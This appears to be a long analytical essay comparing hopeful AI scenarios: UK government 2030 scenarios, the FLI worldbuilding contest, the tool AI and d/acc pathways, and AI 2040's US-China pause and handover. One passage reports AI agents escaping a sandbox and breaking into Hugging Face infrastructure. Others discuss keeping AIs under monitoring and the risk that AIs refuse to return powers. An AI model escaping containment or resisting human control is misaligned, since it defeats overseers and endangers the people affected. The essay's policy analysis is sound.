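| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score is not always good, as the job displacement column shows. Considerable change is possible even with a low score, since AI in 2030 is much more capable at a capability score of 1 than it was when the scenarios appeared in June 2026.

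A five-point scale can express more than yes or no, but it also allows far more combinations. Six factors give 64 combinations with two values each and 15,625 with five. For the 2026 set, the Office reviewed the uncertainties from its earlier set and kept them largely unchanged. The main change was to separate job displacement from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing many people.

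"Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" are particularly useful to compare because AI is equally capable in both and can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In "Augmented Growth", unemployment stays stable and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In "Transformation Economy", unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. The outcomes differ because of how firms use the technology, who owns it and whether countries cooperate, and governments can influence all three.

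"Augmented Growth" is the most hopeful of the five scenarios, but it has drawbacks. Many workers lose skills because they rely on AI, and some low-skilled jobs become more demanding and less rewarding. People keep their jobs partly because there is not enough computing power to replace them, so more data centres could undermine the job security that workers value most in this future.

The Office expects safety measures to lag when AI improves quickly, so it explains the high scores for security and cooperation by saying that dangerous incidents pushed developers and governments to act. "Licensed utopia" also depends on an incident. In both scenarios, the incidents have to be serious enough to frighten governments without causing a catastrophe. This may be realistic, since many safety laws followed accidents, but no government can responsibly plan for it. A hopeful scenario would be more useful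 if it explained how countries could agree on safety rules before an accident.

Several calmer futures instead depend on AI falling short of investors' expectations. An investment bubble bursts in "Co-Pilot Economy", funding dries up in "A bright winter", and the market falls in 2028 in "Slow Burn". The writers needed something to slow AI down, and they rarely chose government action, apart from the treaty in "Licensed utopia".

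### What happens when a government leaves itself out

In the British case, this is partly deliberate, because the Office left out any new British government policy. It also assumed throughout that neither regulation nor a large redistribution programme, such as a basic income, had interfered with events. The set therefore cannot include a future like the Forum's "civic empowerment and human flourishing", in which a basic income frees people from the need to work.

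This assumption removes one of the main ways a bad development could turn into a good one. In "Transformation Economy", for example, profits flow abroad, tax revenue falls and a small group of professionals and owners takes most of the gains. A real government would probably respond with taxes, benefits or public investment. The scenario shows what could happen if it did not, so its bad outcome is not a forecast for Britain. The Office notes that "more positive futures are possible with the right intervention".

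The set's main assumption also makes good outcomes depend on luck or on foreign governments. "Augmented Growth", the most hopeful scenario, fits that assumption least well because it requires some British involvement. Its safety standards come from a group of allies that includes the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the United Kingdom belongs. Britain presumably had to help negotiate those standards or at least accept them.

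The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five scenarios that officials prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. They started with five uncertainties, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. They cut these to a shortlist of 13, from which experts chose the final five. The officials deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario because most of the experts they consulted thought good outcomes would require new policies.

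The scores reflect this decision. Half of the original 32 combinations had high global cooperation, but none of the five published scenarios scored above 3 for it. The only one to reach 3 was "AI Disappoints", in which the technology improves more slowly than expected. Officials who used the set could therefore study how countries might fail to work together, but not what close cooperation on powerful AI might achieve.

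The earlier set had no hopeful scenarios. For the 2026 set, the Office added one, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, so the addition is not evidence that experts had become more optimistic. The Office gave the scenario a 5 for cooperation, and merged two older scenarios about dangerous advanced AI into "Take-Off" to make room for it.

The 2023 team also acknowledged that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. One solution is to write each scenario twice, with and without new policy. Officials could still test their proposals against the version without policy. The other version of "Transformation Economy" could include a tax on AI profits and better support for people who lose their jobs. Its writers would have to explain how Britain could tax companies based in the United States.

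## Hopeful futures built on limited or widely spread AI

The British government left its own future policies out of its scenarios to see where events would lead without them. A scenario maker can also start from a good outcome and ask people how the world could get there. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, did this in its 2022 *Worldbuilding competition*. It chose 20 finalists and then eight winners from 144 teams from 44 countries.

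### Worldbuilding as a contest

Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed and coherent imagined society, as novelists and screenwriters do to give their stories a setting. It is useful for scenarios because the details have to fit together. For example, if most people live to 120 in a timeline, a story set in the same world can't have everyone retiring at 65 unless there is money for 55 years of pensions.

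All entrants had to imagine a 2045 in which AGI has existed for at least five years and AI is transforming the world sector by sector. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising quickly. There have been no major wars or global catastrophes, and the future looks bright. In *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*, Yelizarova, one of the organisers, explains that 2045 is easier to imagine than a distant world where almost everything could be different, because most people alive today would still be around.

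Each entry had four parts. The first was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year. A timeline had to cover at least 23 years to avoid a penalty, which meant at least 46 events and 23 figures. Entrants also wrote two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answered 14 questions and made a picture, video or piece of music.

The questions that the Future of Life Institute published with its call for entries covered topics that most hopeful stories skip. Entrants had to explain how their world kept AGI safe, how it avoided an arms race and whether one AI system was much more powerful than the rest. They also had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1 percent and the poorest 20 percent, and say which human rights Americans enjoyed less than in 2022. To answer these questions, even teams that had imagined a world without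 losers had to look for some. Doing so also helps keep a scenario from being dull, a problem that worried the designers of the World Economic Forum's workshop.

Each entry had to describe a plausible, aspirational world that was consistent with the ground rules, and its four parts had to fit together. The world did not have to be likely or perfect. "We're not trying to push utopia," Yelizarova says in *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022). The public could comment on the finalists before the institute announced the winners, and first prize was $20,000.

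The entries base their good futures on very different things. "Core Central", by a team of seven that included several Cambridge researchers, shared second place. In it, one central AGI system governs the whole world and people eventually move beyond nation states. This would end arms races between countries, but anyone who disliked the government would have nowhere else to go. In another finalist's scenario, better institutions and decision-making tools put people in a stronger position to develop AI safely. In a third, people keep AGI out of practical use, and narrow AI transforms society instead.

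The institute endorsed none of the winning worlds. In its podcast series *Imagine A World*, it asked listeners whether they would want to live in each one. That is a sensible question, but it addresses only whether the worlds are desirable, and the contest was also about plausibility. One winner called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it does in their story and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival.

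### Good luck and good decisions

Some readers of the call for entries thought the rules contradicted each other. They expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, so they could not believe that three great powers would still be balanced five years after AGI. One of the organisers replied that the contest aimed for a future that was interesting but not too interesting, and that it made sense to vary one thing at a time. The organiser also cited a forecast from the site Metaculus that gave a transition of more than 60 months a probability of about 20 percent. If the rules do require such a slow transition, then by that forecast any world that obeys them has a probability of at most about 20 percent, even before counting the risk of war.

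Another commenter made a more useful criticism, comparing the contest to planning for Covid in January 2020. If somebody had asked for hopeful stories then, people would have described a virus that was not very infectious and vaccines that worked better than the real ones did. A government planning around these stories might have chosen lockdowns harsh enough to hurt the economy but too weak to stop the virus.

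As a remedy, the commenter proposed starting from realistic conditions and reaching the good outcome only through people's actions. Those actions can be extremely difficult, because people can still aim for them. A scenario could include a huge increase in spending on AI safety research, but not a discovery that the problem was easy. The six-month breakthrough in the think tank's "Licensed utopia" would probably break this rule. Scenario makers could apply it by marking every event on their timeline as either a decision or luck.

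### Two pathways to 2035

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* has fewer ground rules. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote its two futures, tool AI and d/acc, as alternatives to the race for AGI, so they did not have to explain how the world survives AGI. For each future, they give a timeline, the conditions that would make it possible, and its tensions and trade-offs.

The Foresight Institute recruited a separate group of 13 contributors for each future. Petrini and Erkers interviewed them, collected several rounds of comments on the drafts and combined each group's views into a single story. The tool AI group included the economist Anton Korinek, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and people from Anthropic, DeepMind and Google. The d/acc group included the economist Glen Weyl, Soham Sankaran of the vaccine company PopVax and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform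 Ethereum.

Nobody belonged to both groups, and some members were well-known supporters of the future they advised on. Buterin had coined the term d/acc, and Aguirre had published a long essay in favour of tool AI five months earlier. Supporters know the idea best and can supply realistic details, but are less likely to notice its flaws. The institute could have had the two groups swap drafts for one round.

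The agreement between these projects is also less impressive because a small circle of people is behind them. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which ran the worldbuilding contest, and co-founded Metaculus, which hosts forecasting questions about milestones in both pathways. Deger Turan of Metaculus and Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute advised on d/acc. The Metaculus questions stay open until 2030, so they can give an early sign of whether the world is on either pathway, but not of whether it ends well in 2035.

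### Tool AI: most of the benefits without AGI

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues in detail for the first pathway. It classifies AI systems by how autonomous, general and capable they are. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is highly capable. Each has only one of these properties to a high degree, so people can control it fairly easily. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. AGI has all three, and Aguirre wants nobody to build it for now.

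In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that people would lose surprisingly little. They have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and some of the most capable AI is narrow, such as programs that recognise images or make scientific predictions. Medicine, chemistry and nuclear physics already have human experts who can supply the general judgement, so these fields need better tools. Developers can also combine several limited AI components with ordinary software to build a powerful system in which people can follow what each part does.

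How much people would lose by using AI tools instead of AGI depends on the field. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for analysis and design and six for laboratory work and clinical trials. A tool that made the analysis and design ten times faster would cut the total to 6.4 years, and an AGI that did them instantly would cut it only to six. In mathematics or programming, where nearly all the work is thinking, having a person check every step would slow things down much more.

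Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. But he argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and that almost everyone will still benefit then, whereas a mistake made in a hurry could be permanent. This argument is strongest for a short delay, because about 60 million people die every year, and those whom a faster cure would have saved will not live to benefit.

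In a future built on tool AI, Aguirre expects fewer AI systems to replace whole jobs, but he still thinks AI will probably displace large numbers of workers over a period of years. He proposes some form of universal basic income or assets, and a cultural shift towards valuing work that is hard to automate. The tool AI future therefore raises the same arguments about income and purpose as the Forum's six visions.

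### What would hold developers back

Aguirre's standard for control requires that people make the important decisions themselves and that any system acting on its own have a guarantee that limits what it can do. By a guarantee he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones.

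Developers would still need a motive to meet this standard. Aguirre supports caps on computing power, which governments could enforce with the help of security mechanisms built into AI chips. In a 2026 podcast, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, he also argues for legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

An obvious objection is that autonomous agents will outcompete tools. A company whose AI can finish a job alone doesn't have to pay someone to supervise it, and a laboratory whose AI runs experiments all night will overtake one where work stops when the researchers go home.

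Liability could change this calculation. Suppose a report costs $300 when an accountant writes it with an AI tool and $100 when an agent writes it alone. Once in every 200 reports, the agent makes a mistake that costs other people $50,000, or $250 per report on average. If the company doesn't have to pay for the damage, it will choose the agent. If it does, the agent's report costs $350 on average, and the accountant's is cheaper, assuming the accountant catches such mistakes.

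But if agents improve and make the mistake only once in 500 reports, the average damage falls to $100 per report and the agent is again the better choice, at $200. Liability therefore discourages autonomy only when agents are unreliable. It also fails for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

Insurance could extend liability's reach. If companies had to insure their AI, they would have a reason to make it safer, because insurers could charge less for safer AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes this effect but also reports that insurers are withdrawing from AI. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would price AI risks in a way that makes companies safer. A post by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is more hopeful, but only if many other conditions are met.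 Iskandar Haykel of the American policy group ARI suggests combining several approaches to harm done by AI agents, including no-fault compensation for victims.

No court could impose liability between countries. Aguirre argues that an AGI race between the United States and China would only decide "which nation superintelligence gets first", because uncontrolled AI would take power away from whoever built it. He would like the American government to launch something like the Apollo programme for secure and controllable AI instead. His argument gives governments a selfish reason to stop racing, but a government that trusts its own engineers to control AGI would still want to win.

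### Tools after the spread of agents

The objection has been correct about the market so far, since AI agents are widely used in 2026. In his March 2025 essay, Aguirre could still write that most AI systems kept people deeply involved in what they did. He also thought tool AI was probably manageable "at least as long as" it stayed comparable to the best systems of the time. Agents have improved greatly since then, so his cautious optimism doesn't necessarily apply to current systems.

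A hopeful scenario can become outdated just as quickly. *AI in 2035*, which imagines a humane society built on small local models, assumed that generally useful agents would not arrive within about ten years. The author stated this assumption explicitly, so readers can see which part of the story needs rewriting.

However, events in the same year have strengthened the case for limits. LawAI (2026) reports that by August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A sandbox is supposed to provide the kind of limit that Aguirre wants developers to guarantee.

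So agents do outcompete tool AI when nobody restricts them, and they are still not easy to control. A tool AI scenario written today would have to explain how governments restrict systems that many companies already depend on, and why those companies would accept it. Having developers simply decide against building agents would not be enough. The most realistic version may be a compromise in which agents do narrow jobs under strict limits while people keep the important decisions. It could also be a temporary stage, as in *AI 2040*, where governments agree to delay superintelligence.

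### d/acc: spreading defences

The second pathway is about which technologies people develop first. Buterin introduced d/acc in late 2023 as an alternative to e/acc, a movement that wants to accelerate technology without prioritising defence.

The table shows four of the technologies that Buterin discusses in *d/acc* (2025) and how each could protect people without a central authority.

| Technology | What it protects against | Who can use it |
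|---|---|---|
| Open-source vaccines | Natural and artificial epidemics | Any qualified manufacturer, because the design is public |
| Cleaner indoor air | Airborne diseases, including unknown ones | Any school, office or household that installs the equipment |
| Community Notes | Misleading posts on the social network X | Users, who write and rate the notes themselves |
| Prediction markets | Poor information about future events | Anyone who thinks the current price is wrong |

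Several partial defences can together prevent a catastrophe. Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it on to three others. Cleaner air that halves transmission reduces this to 1.5, but 1,000 cases still grow to about 58,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. A vaccine that halves transmission again reduces it to 0.75, and the tenth round has about 56 new cases. Neither defence would stop the outbreak alone, and neither requires anyone to identify the attacker.

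This is how d/acc is supposed to avoid concentrated power. A government could also prevent artificial epidemics by watching every laboratory and biologist, but it could then use that surveillance system against its opponents. If buildings and vaccines stop most outbreaks, there is less need for such a system. The principle fits Community Notes less well, because users decide which corrections appear but a single company owns the platform and could switch the feature off.

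The Foresight Institute applies the same idea to a whole society. In its d/acc future, people coordinate from the bottom up and rely on privacy-protecting infrastructure and systems that keep working after an attack. The Centre for Future Generations left a similar future, with open models and no large-scale misuse, out of its set of scenarios.

### Who pays for the defences

Defences are often not very profitable to sell. An office that cleans its air also protects its workers' families, who pay nothing for it, so most offices will buy less clean air than society needs. Economists call such things public goods, and how to fund them is one of the main subjects of Buterin's essay.

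Buterin, Weyl and the economist Zoë Hitzig devised one method, quadratic funding. Another d/acc contributor, Kevin Owocki, co-founded Gitcoin, which has used the method to fund software projects. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000, whereas if one person gives $100, it gets (√100)² = $100. The method therefore directs money to projects with many supporters, even if those supporters are poor.

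But the 100 donors paid only $100 of the $10,000. The other $9,900 came from a matching fund, which somebody has to fill. If that is a rich donor or a government, they could regain some central power through the budget. Someone with 100 fake accounts could also turn $100 into $10,000, so the organisers need to reliably check that donors are real people, preferably without collecting everyone's personal data. A d/acc scenario should specify where the matching money comes from, since clean air in every school costs far more than most software projects.

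### When attackers get the technology too

Critics can object that spreading powerful technology also arms attackers. Supporters of d/acc can reply that it spreads only defences. This reply is convincing for air filters, which are useless as weapons, but less convincing for technology that can be used for both defence and attack. For example, an AI system that finds security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break into it.

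The dispute matters most for open-weight models. Aguirre points out that anyone who can download and modify a model can remove most of its safeguards, and he wants strong restrictions on what developers may release. He also doubts that open models would do much to spread power. He notes that free operating systems have existed for decades, but Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. He would rather have publicly owned or non-profit AI developers, a public fund that holds shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

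As of December 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. This eases the concern that one or two companies will control AI, although running the largest models still takes expensive hardware. But a dangerous ability in a closed model could also appear in an open-weight model, without safeguards, a few months later. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but this would work only if every leading open-weight developer did it.

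Whether defenders can use those months depends on how long the defence takes. A software company can often fix a serious flaw within days of learning about it. The first Covid vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and fitting most buildings with better ventilation would take years. So a short lead may be enough for computer security but not for biology. The slow defences need to be in place before the dangerous models exist, so people would have to pay for them before anyone could prove they were necessary.

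The Government Office for Science's scenarios reflect the same uncertainty about open models. Security is low in "Open Frontier", where access is widest. It is even lower in "Take-Off", where access is much more restricted, because limiting access doesn't make AI safe if the few who have it can't control it.

### Combining the two

In the podcast *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), Erkers discusses how to combine the pathways. They fit together in many places. Narrow AI tools can speed up vaccine design, and Aguirre himself wants AI to help secure software and trace where information comes from, both defensive uses. People could share such tools widely while keeping more general and autonomous systems under strict control.

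The conflict is over who decides where to draw that line. To enforce a cap on computing power, somebody must be able to inspect the world's large data centres, and supporters of d/acc would worry about giving anyone that much authority. Dividing the authority would keep any single government or company from approving a new system or blocking a rival's on its own, but several bodies would then have to agree before stopping a dangerous model.

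## Writing one detailed path to a good outcome: AI 2040

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China distrust each other but share the authority to stop a dangerous model. They inspect each other's data centres and decide together how capable AI may become. This delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and people use the time to make AI safe and spread its benefits. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

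### Working backwards, then forwards

The table applies backcasting to the main events of *AI 2040*. It starts from the good outcome and lists what must be in place before each stage.

| Stage | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Around 2040, people hand some powers to AI they trust | Years of safety research, much of it by AI as capable as top human experts |
| In the mid-2030s, both countries pause at that level | A limit on AI capability that each country can check |
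| In the early 2030s, they raise the limit together | Monitoring equipment in nearly all large AI data centres |
| In 2029, they reach an agreement | A president who wants one, and equipment that is nearly ready |

The last row has a timing problem. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to get ready. If engineers wait until the two countries have signed, they will finish in 2030 or 2031, but without a slowdown, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The engineers therefore have to start by about 2028, before the president who signs the agreement takes office.

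Scenario scrutiny is a way to find such problems. The AI Futures Project suggests that anyone proposing a policy try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. If the story is hard to write, the policy is less likely to work than it seemed, or has worse side effects than its supporters admit. The project's October 2025 essay on the method gives much the same example as the one above, in which writing out the plan showed that work on verification technology had to start earlier.

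Backcasting alone can miss the people who will try to prevent the good outcome, because the planner has already assumed success. A writer who tells the story forwards has to decide what China does with any chips it has hidden, and what the United States does when it suspects hidden chips. The AI Futures Project thinks few people test proposals this way because doing so exposes flaws in their own ideas, and testing a rival's idea is a lot of work for little gain.

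### A government that makes only good choices

The story begins in a world like *AI 2027*'s, with companies racing towards superintelligence. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 American presidential election, and the new government has to choose a response. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the five options in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| Plan | What the United States does |
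|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down |
| B | Sabotages foreign AI projects to gain time |
| C | Uses up its lead over China to work on safety |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts down the development of more advanced AI |

Unusually, AI 2040 assumes that the United States has exceptional foresight and makes only good choices. All other countries behave as the writers would expect in real life, including cheating when it benefits them. The Government Office for Science did the opposite in its scenarios, which leave out new British policy but include action by the rest of the world.

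This rule lets readers ask whether the plan would work before asking whether anyone would adopt it. No president should try a plan that fails even under a wise American government, but success under such a government doesn't show that a real president would choose the plan. The AI Futures Project says it is predicting only the plan's effects, not its adoption.

However, the rule covers much more than one wise decision in 2029. Voters have to support good policies throughout, and the elections of 2032 and 2036 must not bring in a president who abandons the deal. To make this believable, "AI 2040" includes AI forecasters that advise voters, politicians and the media on what each policy would do. That people would trust these forecasters while AI is taking their jobs is itself a large assumption.

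### From the agreement to the pause

The team spent much of its effort working out why China would sign. According to Alexander, Chinese leaders would share American fears that events are moving too fast and that people could lose control of AI. They would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position.

Since neither side trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The governments begin with the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that every new chip goes to a licensed customer.

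Next, the governments look for the existing chips. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records lead to most of the others. The team estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of the chips. Finally, the governments move the chips to data centres that the other country may inspect.

Monitoring would be cheap compared with the data centres. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. For a $50 billion data centre, that is $50 million to $500 million.

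The inspectors also need to understand what they see, so companies have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research, though conversations with customers remain private. Kokotajlo expects this openness to improve safety research and to let outsiders find out which values a company puts into its AI. It would also let companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or president controls the most capable systems. Each country continues to regulate its own companies.

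*Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic account, describes a crude, improvised emergency deal that gradually becomes a reliable system. Other countries join with little say over the rules, and in return they get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

From the early 2030s, the two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be. They raise it at the same time and by the same amount, and private companies train new models up to the limit. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising it once AI matches the best human experts. Because these systems may still have goals of their own, people keep them in closely guarded data centres and monitor them.

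Alexander gives three reasons why the pause can't last forever. Agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A hidden project with the remaining 1.5 percent of chips could eventually build dangerous AI, although the team calculates this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a model that needs a giant data centre today may one day need only a university's computers, which inspectors could never find.

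The openness of the research makes the last two problems worse, because a hidden project can read everything public projects discover. If the world's computing power doubles every year and the hidden stock stays the same, the hidden share falls from 1.5 percent to about 0.05 percent after five years. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model by an even larger factor, the hidden project still comes closer to building one.

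### What happens if the deal breaks down

While the countries wait, they continue to build data centres. Kokotajlo points out that if they then started racing again, they could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before the deal. AI would then improve faster than it would have without any agreement.

The team's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries place new data centres where the other side can easily destroy them. If the agreement broke down, everyone would return to roughly where they started. In the story, Chinese data centres are in Canada and American ones are in Mongolia.

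In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, Vitalik Buterin, who coined the term d/acc, says this design has the advantage of concentrating less power than most ways of pausing AI. Several countries could each shut down AI for the whole world, but none could shut it down only for its enemies.

Its effect on the risk of war is harder to judge. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because submarines survive a first strike, so a government that receives a false alarm can wait. Vulnerable data centres could instead push governments to act early. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that countries might seize, sabotage or attack them for fear of losing them. The host countries may also object. One reader quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China chose Canada because it is an easy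 target for the United States.

### Growth, jobs and the dividend

While AI development slows, everything else speeds up, because billions of expert-level AIs can do research, design robots and run factories. The table gives the main figures.

| Figure | Date in the story | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million AI agents, each working at 20 times human speed | 2033 | Webull |
| Economic growth of about 85 percent a year | 2032–33 | Rodriguez and Cox |
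| 8 percent of Americans in paid work | 2036–37 | Rodriguez and Cox |
| Citizen's dividend of $25,000 per person a year | 2033 | Alexander |
| Citizen's dividend of $1.6 million per person a year | 2035 | Alexander |
| World economy about 200 times larger | Over the 2030s | Reader quoting the scenario |

Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* describes 60 million AI agents that run at 20 times human speed and never stop working. If each does 20 times as much work as a person in the same time, together they would do the work of about five billion full-time employees, which is more than the world's labour force. This helps explain why only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs a few years later, compared with about 60 percent of adults now.

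Growth of 85 percent a year is far above what economists forecast. At that rate, the economy would grow as much in one year as it does in 21 years at 3 percent. It would reach ten times its size, as the World Economic Forum envisions, in less than four years. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post quotes a footnote in which the world economy grows about 200-fold over the whole decade, an average of 70 percent a year.

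The writers think growth could be even faster, but in the story countries limit themselves to one doubling a year by capping and trading computing power, partly for military reasons. Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would be nine times larger relative to China's than at the start, and China would have good reason to fear it. Governments also confine the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitor, so that nobody can secretly turn a medical technology into a weapon.

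The dividend, $25,000 a year per person, is the hardest figure to make sense of. It is about twice the basic income in the recent American survey of policy preferences, and it would lift a person living alone well above the present poverty line. Paying it to 340 million Americans would cost $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what the country produces now, but an economy growing by 85 percent a year could afford that.

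But the dividend then rises 64-fold in two years, from $25,000 to $1.6 million, while an economy that doubles every year grows fourfold in that time. The dividend rises faster because the government in the story ties it to computing power, which grows much faster than the economy. The amounts are also adjusted for extreme deflation in most other goods, so a family of four would not have $6.4 million to spend at today's prices. Webull puts the 2035 figure at $1 million, which would still be a 40-fold rise.

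Kokotajlo expects people to feel incredibly wealthy compared with ten years earlier, with cheap goods and new homes built by robots. He is much less sure about their social lives. He expects political parties and ideologies to collapse and new ones to replace them, and finds the prospect "bewildering and scary" but possibly good.

### The handover

During the pause, the expert-level AIs work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem in ten years by themselves, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could solve it in a few. If they can't, the pause continues.

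Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs share their values, they give the AIs what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and ministers still make everyday policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This is meant to remove the dangers that made a long pause risky, such as war or a broken agreement, so that there is no hurry to build superintelligence. In the story, the AIs start building it soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is only for narrative flow, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure.

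Whoever decides whether to hand these powers to AIs has to judge the AIs correctly, because the AIs could refuse to give the powers back. The AIs also need good judgement about ethics and other philosophical questions, because people will rely on their advice about the long-term future. In the Alignment Forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors conceded that making AIs this competent "may be very difficult and not happen by default", and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

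### The odds

Individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to Friedman. Rodriguez and Cox report 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain the higher figures. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly considers the chances of a joint pause with China "very low" but thinks one is worth trying for, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

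Signing the agreement would not be enough. Friedman also cites the team's estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, the annual risk *p* follows from the 52 percent chance that the agreement survives:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.52, so *p* = 1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 0.063

This is about 6 percent a year. The table shows how a small annual risk adds up.

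| Years since the agreement | Chance that it is still working |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 11 (from 2029 to 2040) | 49% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 14% |
| 50 | 4% |

The real risk would vary, and would probably rise when a new president took office or when inspectors found hidden chips. But the table helps explain why the team prefers Plan A to a complete halt, since at 6 percent a year, a 50-year halt would very probably fail. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two objections to a permanent pause: it would almost certainly fall apart within years or decades, and it could not stop every secret project.

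The same arithmetic lowers the odds of Plan A. If the 3 to 15 percent covers only adoption, the chance that governments adopt the plan and it lasts until 2040 is about 1.5 to 7 percent. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

He recommends the plan anyway because he thinks every alternative is worse. In his view, AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 percent without the plan and 15 percent with it. A campaign that made adoption one percentage point more likely would then reduce the risk by 0.35 percentage points, which is a lot for a catastrophe this large. The low odds of adoption are therefore a weak objection for people who accept his estimates. A better objection is that the same effort might achieve more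 if it went into a less ambitious plan.

### The politics that the plan needs

Friedman argues for such a plan. His main complaint is that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. Both countries may fear uncontrolled AI, but they also compete for power, and a shared fear doesn't settle which one keeps the lead.

Plan A makes the deal attractive to China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would be easier to sell in Washington, but Beijing would see it as containment. There may be no deal both governments would accept, however good the monitoring equipment.

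He also doubts that either government could do its part. An American president can't simply command AI companies, because Congress controls the budget, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. China can direct its companies but is badly suited to independent audits and to openness about military work. Friedman thinks the plan gives each country the other's strengths. The rule of the exercise covers the American half of this objection, but it also removes the obstacles that an American official would most need to know about. It doesn't cover the Chinese half, because China is supposed to behave realistically.

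A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post noticed that nationalizing the AI companies was missing as an option. If AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 election and voters dislike the companies, a candidate could promise to take them over. The commenter thinks existing law would allow this and doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

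The replies mostly concern how quickly politics can change. Mowshowitz points out that peace agreements often look impossible until the day governments sign them, and that few people in January 2020 expected long lockdowns and huge cash payments. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, adds that the plan would still be useful if governments carried out only part of it, because verification and openness alone would help a good deal.

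Covid showed that governments can act drastically in a crisis, but they did so mostly at home, and Plan A also requires two rivals to open their most sensitive laboratories to each other. Kokotajlo's own comparison, to the Second World War, is closer. The United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly during the war, even though they had been hostile before it and the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout. But they had a common enemy that was already attacking. To prompt similar cooperation, AI would have to do something equally alarming without doing irreparable harm, and several other hopeful scenarios depend on the same kind of luck.

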